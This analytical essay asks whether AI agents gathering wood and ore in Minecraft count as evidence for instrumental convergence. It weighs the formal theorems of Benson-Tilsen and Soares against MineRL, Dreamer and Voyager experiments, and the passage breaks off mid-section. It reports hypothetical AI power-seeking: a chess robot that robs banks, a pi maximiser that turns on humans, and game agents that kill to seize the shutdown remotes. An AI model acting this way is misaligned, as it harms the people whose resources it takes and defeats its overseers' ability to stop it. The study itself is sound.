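# Does resource gathering in Minecraft tell us anything about real-world instrumental convergence?

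## Minecraft's crafting economy and the claim it is compared with

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with widely different final goals will pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. Philosophers and AI researchers use it to predict how advanced AI systems might behave when nobody knows their final goals. The prediction worries many of them because people already hold most of the resources such a system could use. The claim began as an argument from first principles, and writers have since looked for examples of it. Some see a small-scale case in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather raw materials and turn them into tools and buildings, because AI agents that play it collect wood, stone and iron on the way to almost any goal. Judging the comparison requires some knowledge of the game and a more exact statement of the claim, which has stronger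 and weaker versions.

### Survival mode

A Minecraft world is made of cubic blocks, each a metre on a side, of materials such as grass, sand, wood, stone and ores. Each new game generates a new landscape with forests, deserts, oceans and caves, and players can dig up or place nearly every block. Creative mode supplies every kind of block without limit, so players don't need to gather anything. In survival mode, players start with an empty inventory and have to get everything from the world.

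Survival mode also adds ways to fail. The player has a health bar and a hunger bar; hunger grows with exertion, and food relieves it. A day lasts twenty minutes of real time, and monsters appear and attack after dark. A player who dies returns with nothing to the starting point, or to the last bed they slept in, and whatever they carried lies where they fell for about five minutes before it disappears. The main inventory has 36 slots, and most raw materials stack 64 to a slot, so one player can carry more than two thousand logs. Players can store more in chests. The game assigns no task. Defeating a dragon brings up the closing credits, but the world carries on afterwards, and many players never look for the dragon.

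Most of the gathering in Minecraft results from two rules. The first is that what a block yields depends on what the player holds while breaking it. A player can collect logs from a tree with bare hands, but stone breaks slowly by hand and yields nothing. The second is that a player makes an item from other items by following a recipe, a fixed pattern for arranging the ingredients on a grid. Every player carries a two-by-two grid, and a crafting table provides a three-by-three one. Raw materials, recipes and tools together form the game's crafting economy.

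### From a log to a diamond

Players and researchers often aim for diamonds, and the usual route to one shows how the two rules work together. The player first breaks three logs from a tree by hand and turns each into four planks, for a total of twelve. Four planks make a crafting table. Two planks, one above the other, make four sticks, and the player does this twice to get eight. Three more planks and two of the sticks make a wooden pickaxe, leaving one plank.

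The player can now mine stone with the wooden pickaxe to get cobblestone. Three pieces of cobblestone and two sticks make a stone pickaxe, and eight more pieces, placed around the edge of the grid, make a furnace. A wooden pickaxe gets nothing from iron ore, but a stone one can mine the three blocks the player needs. The furnace smelts these into three iron ingots. One lump of coal is enough fuel, since it smelts eight items. A player without coal can burn two planks, which smelt exactly three items, so a fourth log provides enough wood. Three ingots and two sticks make an iron pickaxe. wikiHow's *Make a Pickaxe on Minecraft* confirms that diamond ore needs a pickaxe of iron or better.

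Getting a diamond takes at least three or four logs, eleven pieces of cobblestone, three blocks of iron ore and perhaps one lump of coal, and real play takes more. According to *Pickaxe*, an entry in a player-written wiki, a wooden pickaxe lasts for 59 uses and a stone one for 131. A player who tunnels down to the depths where diamonds are common can wear out more than one stone pickaxe on the way. This makes it harder to measure surplus gathering, which means collecting more of a resource than the current goal requires. An agent that cuts ten logs for a diamond may be hoarding, or it may be sensibly allowing for broken tools.

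Wood is the first material in the crafting chain, and every pickaxe needs it for the handle. It is the game's clearest universal prerequisite, meaning an item required on every route to most other items. Players can sometimes skip gathering it, because some chests contain iron tools and some villagers sell them, but a player who starts with nothing in an ordinary forest will nearly always begin by collecting wood.

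### The agents that play it

Researchers have built three main kinds of agent for Minecraft. Reinforcement learners try actions, receive a numerical reward, and shift towards whatever earned more of it. Imitators learn from recordings of people. The best known, OpenAI's VPT (2022), learned from a very large collection of gameplay video to operate the keyboard and mouse as a human player would. Language-model agents, the most recent kind, use a system such as GPT to break a goal into steps, which a lower-level controller or a piece of code then carries out. *Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera, describes an experiment in which 25 such agents started far apart with empty inventories and were told to explore and gather items. After thirty minutes the agents had collected 17 different items on average, and the best had 30 to 40, about as many as a human with some experience of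 the game.

Agents still struggle with long chains of prerequisites. *MineEvolve* (2026) covers 70 tasks, nearly all of which start from an empty inventory. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, the best of the five systems compared succeeded about 77% of the time on tasks with wooden, stone and golden items, and about 40% of the time on tasks with iron, diamond, armour and redstone (the game's equivalent of electrical wiring). Agents often failed on the harder tasks because they had skipped a prerequisite or lacked a tool. So an agent that fails to gather something may still have had a reason to gather it.

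### Where the claim comes from

The argument for instrumental convergence goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in March 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is a drive to acquire resources. In the transcript of the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that more space, time, matter and free energy help a system do better at almost all goals, and that nothing in the goal itself makes the system care whom it hurts in getting them.

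Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. Its goal looks harmless, but it needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and tutors. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later piece on Omohundro's website, extends the example to a robot that breaks into computers and robs banks. It adds that resources a system acquires early serve it for longer, and that an early start helps it keep others from using them.

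Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its present name and standard definition. He called certain instrumental values convergent because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many different final goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these values, and discussed five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses suggest that a very capable system could have almost any final goal, but that some of its intermediate goals would still be predictable.

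Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that most people file tax returns because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to file. Similarly, an agent in Minecraft needs only a goal that requires wood and some understanding of how to reach that goal to start collecting wood, even if it has no fondness for wood itself.

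Bostrom qualifies his claim about resource acquisition in two ways. An agent may find further acquisition a waste of effort if it lacks the technology to gather resources easily or turn them into something useful. It may also have nothing left to pursue if its rivals have already taken everything. His strongest statements about unlimited acquisition concern a superintelligent system with no serious rivals.

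Whether a strategy counts as convergent also depends on how general it is. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia on AI alignment, proposes a rough test: a class of strategies is convergent if, for at least 90% of a very large set of possible goals, the best strategy the agent can find falls inside the class. A strategy can beat doing nothing without being the best, just as a $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco when a $400 one would too. On this test, "acquire resources" is a strong candidate because it is so broad. The entry gives mining with pickaxes as a much weaker candidate, since some quite different method of acquiring resources may well be better. That is plainly right in the real world, but in Minecraft the pickaxe has few competitors because the rules exclude most of the alternatives.

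### Usefulness, pursuit and conflict

Bostrom's definition infers that many agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help with most goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow denies that this follows. He observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he might fail and does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get. Whether a thing is worth pursuing depends on what it takes to get, the odds of success and the alternatives. From here on, this report uses Gallow's distinction between usefulness and pursuit, with one change. Gallow asks what it would be rational for an ideal agent with randomly chosen desires to pursue, whereas Minecraft experiments involve agents that people have trained, which may be far from ideal.

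The usefulness claim is that in a given environment, resources help with most goals an agent could have. In Minecraft, a boat takes five planks and a bed takes three planks and some wool, so wood helps a player who wants either. In the real world, electricity helps both a hospital and a car factory, though their goals have little in common. The claim is limited to most goals because exceptions are easy to construct. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so stopping to hoard resources would delay the delivery. Likewise, a Minecraft agent told to reach the nearest hilltop has no use for the forest on the way.

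The pursuit claim is that trained agents will in fact seek resources under most of the goals they are given. One instance would be a Minecraft agent that is sent for a boat, then a bed, then a furnace, and heads for the trees first each time although no instruction mentions wood. A real-world instance would be an office software agent that receives unrelated assignments, such as translating an archive and forecasting sales, and asks for more computing time at the start of each. Resources could be useful without agents pursuing them, if the agents failed to notice what would help or if gathering wasn't worth the effort. Agents could also pursue resources that are of little use to them, if training had left them with a habit of collecting things that their present goal does not call for.

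The conflict claim, the strongest, is that agents will take more resources than they need, against the interests of the people who hold them. A Minecraft agent would support it if, when asked for one wooden door, it took planks from another player's house until it had filled a chest. Omohundro imagines a real-world equivalent, a chess robot that robs banks. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that yields more digits, but would turn on them once it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

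An agent can take more than it needs without taking what belongs to others. If it fills chests with logs in an empty forest, it harms nobody. It is also hard to define what an agent "needs" when it maximises the probability of success. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32, and it has no reason to stop if checking has no downside for it. An agent with a small goal may therefore still use a lot of resources.

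### What makes one system an analogue of another

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse described how scientists reason from one system to another. Her main example was the theory that treats a gas as a collection of tiny billiard balls. Gas molecules share some properties with billiard balls, such as moving, colliding and passing on momentum, and Hesse called these the positive analogy. She called the properties that gas molecules certainly lack, such as colour, the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of the properties that nobody yet knows whether gas molecules share. It is the useful part for research, because physicists can use what they know about billiard balls to decide what to look for in gases.

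For Hesse, an analogy needs more than similar parts. It supports a prediction when the causal connections between properties in the familiar system are of a kind that could also hold in the unfamiliar one. Known differences don't weaken the prediction if they are not involved in those connections. Billiard balls are coloured and molecules are not, but colour doesn't affect how balls rebound.

Minecraft shares several features with the real world, including sequences of actions towards a goal, goods used to make other goods, tools that give access to better materials, and limited time. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents gather certain resources because most goals require them. Two agents can walk to the same tree, one because it needs wood for a boat and the other because its training rewarded it for collecting logs, but only the first goes for the reason that instrumental convergence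 describes.

The negative analogy is long, and most of it is harmless; nobody thinks that it matters that Minecraft's trees are square. Disagreement centres on four differences. All four are real, and what remains neutral, in Hesse's sense, is whether the connection between usefulness and gathering depends on them:

- Minecraft's designers drew up its dependency graph, the network showing which items a player must obtain before which others, whereas no one designed the real economy as a whole.
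- A Minecraft world contains far more wood, stone and iron than one player can use, usually with no rival after them, while in the real world many resources are scarce and contested.
- The trees and ores in most Minecraft experiments belong to nobody, while people, firms and governments own or control most of what an AI system could use.
- Minecraft agents usually act over a short horizon, the length of time over which an agent acts and over which its gains count, whereas a system at work in the real world could keep what it acquired for years.

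## The case that Minecraft supports the real-world claim

Someone who thinks Minecraft supports the real-world claim can accept all four differences and still argue that agents gather useful resources in both settings. On this view, agents gather a resource because it is easy to get and helps with most of the goals they might have. Wood meets both conditions in Minecraft, and energy and computing power meet them in the real world, so agents should behave alike in both.

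### Easy tests come first

Some contributors to online debates about AI safety argue that any game with resources or money is a fair test of instrumental convergence. Acquiring resources is one of the five things Bostrom expects many agents to pursue, so training an agent on such a game and checking whether it acquires them tests the theory directly. These contributors accept that the result will surprise few people, but they think a theory should pass its central, unsurprising tests before anyone looks for exotic ones, just as a new theory of gravity has to get falling stones right before astronomers try it on galaxies. If capable Minecraft agents with many different goals did not gather wood, that would be evidence against the theory.

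The argument is right about what a failure would mean, but a success is less informative. Nearly every account of agent behaviour implies that an agent building a wooden boat will collect wood. Some sceptics also accept only examples that surprise them.

The test also needs a game whose goal is something other than resources. In a strategy game won by conquest, an agent that seizes the whole map is just pursuing its final goal. Minecraft has no set task, so experimenters can vary the goal and see whether the gathering stays the same.

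*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) chose Minecraft for a related reason. The competition was meant to test methods by which agents learn what people want from human feedback. Many Atari games are less suitable for this because an agent that makes the wrong moves gets stuck or dies, so even agents that explore out of curiosity and never receive a reward tend to score well. People pursue a wide variety of goals in Minecraft, which makes it harder for an agent to infer the intended goal from the game itself. The organisers hoped that methods that worked there would also work in real settings.

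The competition's four tasks were to find a cave, to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, to pen a pair of animals in a village, and to build a house there in the local style. The organizers supplied the building materials for the pen and the house, and the water buckets for the waterfall. The competition therefore supports the premise that Minecraft allows many goals, but it isn't evidence about whether agents gather resources to reach them.

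Michael Andrzejewski, who has used Minecraft to look for failures in AI agents, argues that it is a good test bed because experiments are easy to repeat, the game resembles the real world in many ways, observers can see what the agent is doing, and researchers can alter the environment to suit different objectives. By resemblance he means that the game is three-dimensional and has many players, so it imitates real spatial and social interactions. That is a reason to trust Minecraft for finding faults in navigation or teamwork. For it to tell us about real-world instrumental convergence, the benefits and drawbacks of gathering resources would have to resemble real ones, and Andrzejewski doesn't argue that they do. In his experiment, the agent created diamond blocks by typing commands, so it didn't have to gather resources.

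*Toy model*, an online post about agents that push boxes around a small board, concludes that convergence grows as the environment becomes richer and more competitive, which is a reason to expect a stronger effect outside simple games. Some of its agents want boxes on a flagged square, one has the opposite goal, and one only wants to protect a weaker class of agents who carry remote controls. The remotes can switch the stronger agents off or change their goals. When only one strong agent is on the board, its behaviour depends heavily on the situation, and the post calls the results "only mildly supportive" of convergence. When all the strong agents are present and the weaker ones press buttons at random, every strong agent has a reason to kill a weaker agent for its remote. Even the protector would kill one of the agents in its care, then use the remote to shut down or change its rivals.

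If that is correct, a simple game understates what would happen in the real world. But the post contains only reasoning about what each agent would want, with no experiment, and its result comes from rivalry and the threat of shutdown. Most Minecraft experiments have neither, so the post gives little reason to think that collecting logs would lead to anything worse.

### A model of agents and resources

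*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives the most exact version of the argument that agents gather resources because they are useful and take little effort to get. Its mathematical model formalizes the intuitions of Omohundro and Bostrom and was written with superintelligent machines in mind. The model also fits a Minecraft builder who wants a house on a plain and does not care what happens to the forest beside it.

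The model divides the world into regions, here the forest and the plain. Each region has a state, such as which trees are standing or how much of the house is built. At each time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state.

The agent also holds a set of resources, which it divides among the regions at each step. What it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there, so it can't lay planks on the plain without allocating planks to it. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and unallocated resources carry over to the next step. "Resource" is broad enough to include techniques and machines, so a pickaxe counts as well as a log. Travel can also require resources, if the model makes the agent's actions in a distant region useless until the agent has the means to get there.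 A Minecraft island that a player can reach only by boat would be such a region.

Finally, the agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of each region. The agent's total score is the sum of these numbers for the final states of all regions, and the agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. The builder is indifferent to the forest because a hundred trees and no trees have the same utility. It acts in the forest only to get resources for use elsewhere.

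The theorems use three more definitions. An action is null if it produces no resources beyond those the agent put in, as when the builder walks among the trees and breaks nothing. A cheap lunch is a sequence of actions in one region that returns the agent's resources at every step and produces something new in at least one step. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Breaking logs by hand is a free lunch, because a player can start with an empty inventory and end up with wood.

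### The three theorems

Theorem 1 assumes that an agent is indifferent to a region and has a cheap lunch available there. It also assumes that the cheap lunch is compatible with one of the agent's best strategies, meaning that it uses only resources which that strategy leaves idle or already sends to the region. Then at least one best strategy takes something from the region. The proof starts from a best strategy that takes nothing from the forest and adds the cheap lunch to it. The house still gets everything it needs, and the state of the forest doesn't affect the score, so the new strategy is exactly as good. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy because it uses nothing.

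This is a weak result. It shows that gathering wood is among the builder's best options, but leaving the trees alone may be just as good. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the agent has to gather. Let *u* be the best score the agent can reach in the other regions with no resources from the forest. Suppose a cheap lunch in the forest would supply what the agent needs for some strategy *b* elsewhere, without taking resources away from *b*. If

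*U*(*b*) > *u*,

where *U*(*b*) is the score that *b* achieves outside the forest, then every best strategy takes something from the forest. Any strategy that takes nothing scores at most *u* on the plain, plus a fixed amount for the forest. Gathering wood and carrying out *b* scores *U*(*b*) plus the same fixed amount, which is more. To put made-up numbers on it, the builder might manage a dirt hut worth 2 without wood and a cottage worth 10 with it. Since 10 is greater than 2, it will fetch wood.

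Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the forest, but only up to a point. Let Δ be the largest difference that any change to the forest could make to the agent's score. The agent's best strategies all take something from the forest if

*U*(*b*) > *u* + Δ.

A builder that would lose at most 5 points from damage to the forest still cuts trees for its cottage, because 10 is greater than 2 + 5. If it could lose 9 points, the inequality fails and the theorem no longer guarantees that it will cut trees, although it might still take one or two. A builder that is indifferent to the forest is the special case in which Δ is zero.

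These proofs don't depend on Minecraft's particular recipes. If boats and beds needed clay, the inequality would hold for clay and agents would gather it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue more generally that most agents will have a strong incentive to take actions that produce more resources than they consume, when those resources widen what an agent can do. They compare this to a game against a far stronger chess program, whose next move is hard to guess although the winner is easy to predict. Similarly, an observer who doesn't know whether a Minecraft agent wants a boat or a barn can still be fairly sure that it will visit the trees. Arbital makes the same point about manufacturing diamonds and paperclips in the real world. The products have almost nothing in common, but the best ways of transporting energy to make them may be very similar.

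The theorems alone don't justify the word "most," however. Each one concerns a single agent with a single utility function, so we need facts about the environment to determine how many possible goals satisfy the inequality. In Minecraft, the relevant fact is that wood is a universal prerequisite for crafting.

The later paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) tries to build the counting into the mathematics by defining convergence for a randomly generated agent that always maximises expected utility. If the agent must choose between a starting point with a forest and one without, the definitions distinguish three strengths of convergence: the agent may be at least as likely to choose the forest, strictly more likely, or almost certain to choose it. Minecraft experimenters could use this scale to ask what proportion of goals favour the forest, instead of only whether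 goals converge on it.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of *m* places, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X. An X stands for something disordered that the agent can no longer use. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the number of 1s in each region times that region's weight, summed over all regions.

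For example, suppose the forest is the row 111 with a weight of zero, and the building plot is the row 000 with a weight of one. If the agent leaves the forest alone, the best it can do is burn one of the plot's three bits and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns the whole forest, it gets three units of energy and fills the plot, for a score of 3. Because using the forest gives a higher score, Theorem 2 applies and every best strategy uses the forest.

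More generally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions start with at least *m* zeros among them, every best strategy burns all the bits in the indifferent region, or all but one. Suppose an agent left two bits there. If a 0 remained in another region, the agent could have burned one of the two bits to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remained, it must have burned bits elsewhere to make its changes, and it could have burned the two spare bits instead. Either way, it could have scored higher.

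An agent that cares a little about the forest may take less from it without sparing it altogether. In the small case, with the plot's weight at one, the agent burns all three forest bits if the forest's weight is below a half, one bit if it is between a half and one, and none if it is above one. Theorem 3 guarantees some burning only up to a weight of two-thirds, so its condition is sufficient but not necessary.

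An agent may change even a region to which it gives a high weight. In the Bit Universe, an agent that values a region ends with at most one 0 there, having burned the others or turned them into 1s. It leaves the row 111 unchanged only because that row is already in the state it prefers.

### Where Minecraft fits the model badly

The builder in the model acts in every region during the same time step, so cutting trees never delays work on the house. A Minecraft player has one body and has to choose. The model can account for this by treating the body as a resource that the agent sends to one region at a time. Gathering wood is then compatible only with strategies that leave the body free for a while. A builder with unlimited time can fetch the wood first and lose nothing, but with a tight deadline the delay may outweigh the benefit of the wood, as it would for Gallow's milk courier.

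Tools cause a smaller problem. A cheap lunch has to return the agent's resources at every step, but a pickaxe loses one of its uses with each block, so mining stone fails the strict definition even though one wooden pickaxe can mine dozens of blocks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's own example of a cheap lunch, solar panels, seems to fail it in the same way, because making a panel uses energy that the panel only returns later. A looser definition that only requires the agent to come out ahead overall would cover both cases, though the proofs would need adjusting. Collecting wood by hand fits the strict definition.

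The model's most important assumption is that the agent always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this treats the agent as more or less omniscient, while real algorithms must use approximations. They conclude that the model is not suited to predicting when a particular bounded agent would start stripping regions of resources. They still think that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region, a sufficiently powerful approximate one very likely would too, provided it could figure out how.

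Current Minecraft agents often can't figure out how to get the resources they need. The systems in *MineEvolve* failed many of the harder tasks because they skipped a prerequisite. Arbital describes the same gap for computing power, where a program won't see "acquire more computing power" as a useful strategy unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more resources. Understanding this is much harder than seeing that a boat needs planks, so an agent could gather wood reliably in Minecraft for years before it gathered computing power in the real world.

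Minecraft is most useful to defenders of the real-world claim because its agents are imperfect, and the theorems cannot show what imperfect agents do. If these agents gather resources sensibly for goals that their designers never rewarded, then gathering doesn't require near-perfect maximisation, and the theorems seem more relevant in practice.

### Three claims, three degrees of support

This argument supports the usefulness claim most strongly. The inequality *U*(*b*) > *u* means that a region's resources help with a given goal, so the usefulness claim is that the inequality holds for most goals. It clearly does in Minecraft, at least for goals that involve making things. Whether it holds in the real world depends on real resources, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares point to some large ones. A square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the living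 matter on it holds around a hundred million more. Minecraft illustrates the idea but provides no evidence about the real quantities.

The pursuit claim follows almost by definition for the model's agent, because that agent always does what scores highest. Gallow objected that people don't generally try to become billionaires, since getting rich takes time and the attempt may fail. The theorems avoid this objection only by considering resources that an agent can gather without lasting loss. Wood in Minecraft comes close to meeting that condition, unlike a fortune. Minecraft therefore supports the pursuit claim best for real resources that an agent can get with almost no sacrifice, such as spare computing time that nobody charges for.

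For trained agents, the claim also needs evidence that they gather resources because those resources help them reach their goals. Scientific American reports that Dreamer, a reinforcement learner, received a point for each of twelve steps towards a diamond, including making planks and mining iron, so its wood gathering shows that the reward worked. Agents can also gather out of habit. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, went on chopping as fast as it could in new environments, and deforested them. An experiment can separate habit from reason by including goals that don't need wood, such as reaching the nearest hilltop. An agent that gathers wood because it recognises that wood is useful for its goal should leave the trees alone on those runs.

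Minecraft gives the conflict claim the least support. Theorem 2 guarantees only that the agent takes something from the region, and a builder who needs twenty logs satisfies the theorem by taking twenty. Under Theorem 1, gathering more than that may be only as good as stopping. The agent in the Bit Universe strips a region almost bare because it nearly always has a use for one more unit of energy. A builder who wants only one house will soon have no use for more wood, unless the extra would protect against accidents.

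Benson-Tilsen and Soares extend the argument to people. If humans live in a region the agent doesn't care about, it will trade with them only while it gains more by trading than by taking their resources. Plentiful resources elsewhere wouldn't protect them, because an agent that gains from both places will use both. Even an agent that cares about the human region will probably reshape it to suit its own preferences, and human preferences are too complicated for the result to match them by luck.

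The philosopher David Thorstad finds the first part of this true but unremarkable. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he reads the theorems as establishing that agents who care nothing for humanity would treat it badly, much as he grinds coffee beans without considering their welfare. He adds that designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe, and if they gave the human region a high weight, the agent would move resources into it. He also replies that the claim that human preferences are too complicated goes well beyond anything the theorems prove. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could answer that designers may find it hard to write a utility function that captures what people value, but this is a separate argument about designing goals, not about gathering.

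The underlying disagreement is about the size of Δ, the most an agent could lose, by its own values, from what happens to a region. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. For an agent in an empty Minecraft forest, Δ is close to zero under almost any goal, since nobody lives there and few goals concern trees. Watching it cut wood therefore gives no information about how large Δ would be where people live.

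## The case that Minecraft shows little, or counts against the claim

Sceptics of the comparison disagree about why Minecraft agents gather wood. Some think the agents do it because people rewarded them for it, told them to, or gave them recordings of players doing it. If so, the gathering reflects those people's decisions and doesn't show that resources attract agents with many different goals. Others accept that the agents gather wood because it helps them, but object that Minecraft makes gathering so easy and so helpful that any competent agent would do it. They think we would learn much only from an agent that didn't gather wood, and that this would be evidence against the real-world claim.

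### Points for logs

Much of the research on diamonds grew out of MineRL, a series of competitions that began in 2019. In the main task, an agent starts at a random place with nothing and tries to get a diamond. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019), in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, judged it practically impossible for an agent to manage this by exploring at random, because diamonds are rare and require so many other items first. The organisers therefore added smaller rewards for the items along the way. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, give the scale they used:

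| Item | Points | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

An agent earned points for an item only once per episode (one attempt at the task). The organisers made the rewards rise steeply for later items so that an agent that came close to getting a diamond would outscore one that only collected the early items every time.

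Google DeepMind's Dreamer, which its makers described in *Nature* in 2025, learned from a flatter reward scale, on which making planks earned as much as making an iron pickaxe. According to Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*, nobody showed Dreamer how to play, and it took about nine days of continuous play to find at least one diamond. So Dreamer can't have copied its gathering from people, but its designers rewarded it for what it made from the wood.

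Arbital uses air travel to illustrate the difference between a goal and a means. Passengers need a ticket to board a plane, but they may buy one only to get somewhere, without enjoying the purchase. If people with many different destinations all buy tickets, an observer can infer that tickets are a useful means. But if a company paid people a dollar for every ticket they bought, people with no wish to fly would buy them too, and the observer could no longer infer what tickets are for.

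A point for a log works like that dollar, because it makes the log worth collecting for a reinforcement learner even if the agent never makes anything from it. The clearest case is Treechop, a MineRL side task in which the agent starts near many trees with an iron axe, earns one point for each unit of wood, and finishes when it has 64. Collecting wood is the whole purpose of the task, so an agent that does it is pursuing its final goal.

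The diamond task is less clear-cut because a log is both a goal and a means. Only the first log, the first piece of stone and the first block of iron ore earn points, but the route to a diamond takes several of each. The first log earns one point, and an agent can earn 546 more by going on to an iron pickaxe, so an agent that maximised its score would fetch logs even if they earned nothing. Defenders of the comparison can fairly say that the small rewards helped agents discover a means that was worth using anyway.

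This reply shows that agents can learn to gather things for later use. It doesn't show convergence, because every reward in the table lies on one route to one goal. Thorstad also notes that an agent can learn to optimise something other than what its designers rewarded in training. The scores therefore can't show whether the trained agent is pursuing logs, pursuing diamonds or only following a habit.

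An experiment that varied the goal and rewarded only the final result could get closer to an answer, and MineRL already has suitable tasks. In one the agent must obtain a bed, in another it must obtain an iron pickaxe, and in a third it only has to walk to a point 64 metres away, which takes no wood.

The 2021 competition also shows how much of an agent's gathering people can build in, since the best gatherers were those whose designers had told them most about what to gather. The research track banned hand-written behaviour and extra rewards and limited training to eight million interactions with the game. Its winner averaged 77 points, fewer than the 99 an agent earns by getting as far as a stone pickaxe. The introductory track had almost no restrictions. Its winning team picked out 20 useful actions for the agent, designed extra rewards to guide it along the chain of items, and averaged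 646 points, with a diamond in 21 of 100 attempts. The runners-up wrote nearly the whole sequence by hand and used a learning algorithm only for chopping trees, which it learned by imitation. The introductory winner also trained on 2.5 billion frames of play, which probably explains part of the gap between the tracks.

Other agents gather because they copy people. Guss and colleagues released more than 60 million recordings of a human player's action paired with the game state. The server gave players in-game currency in proportion to the reward they earned, so they too had an incentive to collect the listed items. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes a MineRL entry, divided the diamond task into five parts along the chain of items and trained an agent for each. It relied on these recordings, only 211 of which covered the full task. OpenAI's VPT learned from about 70,000 hours of online video,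 and the team later added rewards for the items leading to a diamond pickaxe. An agent that only imitated would chop trees even if wood were useless, so long as the people it copied did. Those people presumably had their reasons, so copied gathering is some evidence that wood is useful to human players, but it doesn't show that the agent understands why.

### What Voyager's designers asked for

Language-model agents seem to offer better evidence, because they take instructions in words and don't need a reward for each log they collect. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential example, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to propose tasks, write code to carry them out, and check the results. The agent found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the rival systems tested.

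However, their instructions to GPT-4 explain much of this. They told it that the ultimate goal was to discover as many diverse things as possible and that the next task should be novel, so the player should "look for rare resources" and upgrade its tools with better materials. They asked it to be very specific about which resources to collect. They also ruled out building, planting and trading tasks, because GPT-4 would have needed to see the screen to check the results. Most of the remaining tasks were mining, crafting, smelting and killing. In the sample answer they gave GPT-4, the inventory was empty and the proposed task was to chop down a tree.

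One of Wang and colleagues' tests is harder to explain away. They emptied the inventory of their agent, Voyager, moved it to a new world and gave it four tasks it had not attempted before: to get a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. GPT-4 broke each task into subgoals, and Voyager completed all four tasks in each of three attempts, taking about 20 rounds of prompting on average. A player normally needs both wood and iron for each task, although the task names mention neither.

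Voyager's result is closer to the pursuit claim than anything in MineRL, because the goals differ and the agent has to work out the shared means for itself. But the code-writing instructions told GPT-4 to check for the items a program needed and collect any that were missing. GPT-4 had also learned from internet text, which includes thousands of guides that tell Minecraft players to start with wood. The researchers also chose the four goals, all of which involve getting or making an item. Voyager's success shows that a language model can trace a goal back to its prerequisites, but not that an agent would gather resources for most of the goals someone might give it.

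### A bounty for a surprising example

One contributor to online debates about AI safety was dissatisfied with the usual examples of instrumental convergence and offered $100 to the first person who could produce one that was surprising, natural and reproducible. An example was surprising if the agent had a correct, modest way of doing its task but seized power anyway. The model case was an AI system that takes over the world to research how to duplicate a strawberry. An example was natural if nobody had created it to demonstrate convergence, and reproducible if other people could run it themselves. The bounty went to someone who had modified a chess engine so that its only goal was to advance its king, and had found that with enough search it mostly attacked the opponent first to make the advance safe.

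These conditions exclude most Minecraft examples. An agent that fells a tree to make a boat is not surprising, because the game's designers intended players to make boats that way. An experiment that gave an agent a range of goals, some of which need no wood, would usually fail the naturalness condition, since someone would have to set it up for that purpose. The contributor was prepared to make an exception for a really good example. Minecraft easily meets the reproducibility condition. An agent that was asked for a single door and cleared the whole forest might meet all three.

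Critics of the bounty replied that anyone who refuses to count ordinary resource acquisition is looking for something narrower than instrumental convergence. They are right about the definition. The bounty tested for something close to the conflict claim, and ordinary gathering can be instrumental without qualifying. The naturalness condition is better justified, because someone who builds a small world to produce convergence can keep adjusting the rules until it appears, and a sceptic would learn little from the result.

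### From useful to pursued

Even if agents gathered wood without rewards, recordings or hints, the inference from "resources are useful" to "agents will pursue them" would still be disputed. Three philosophers have questioned it, and their doubts apply to Minecraft in different ways.

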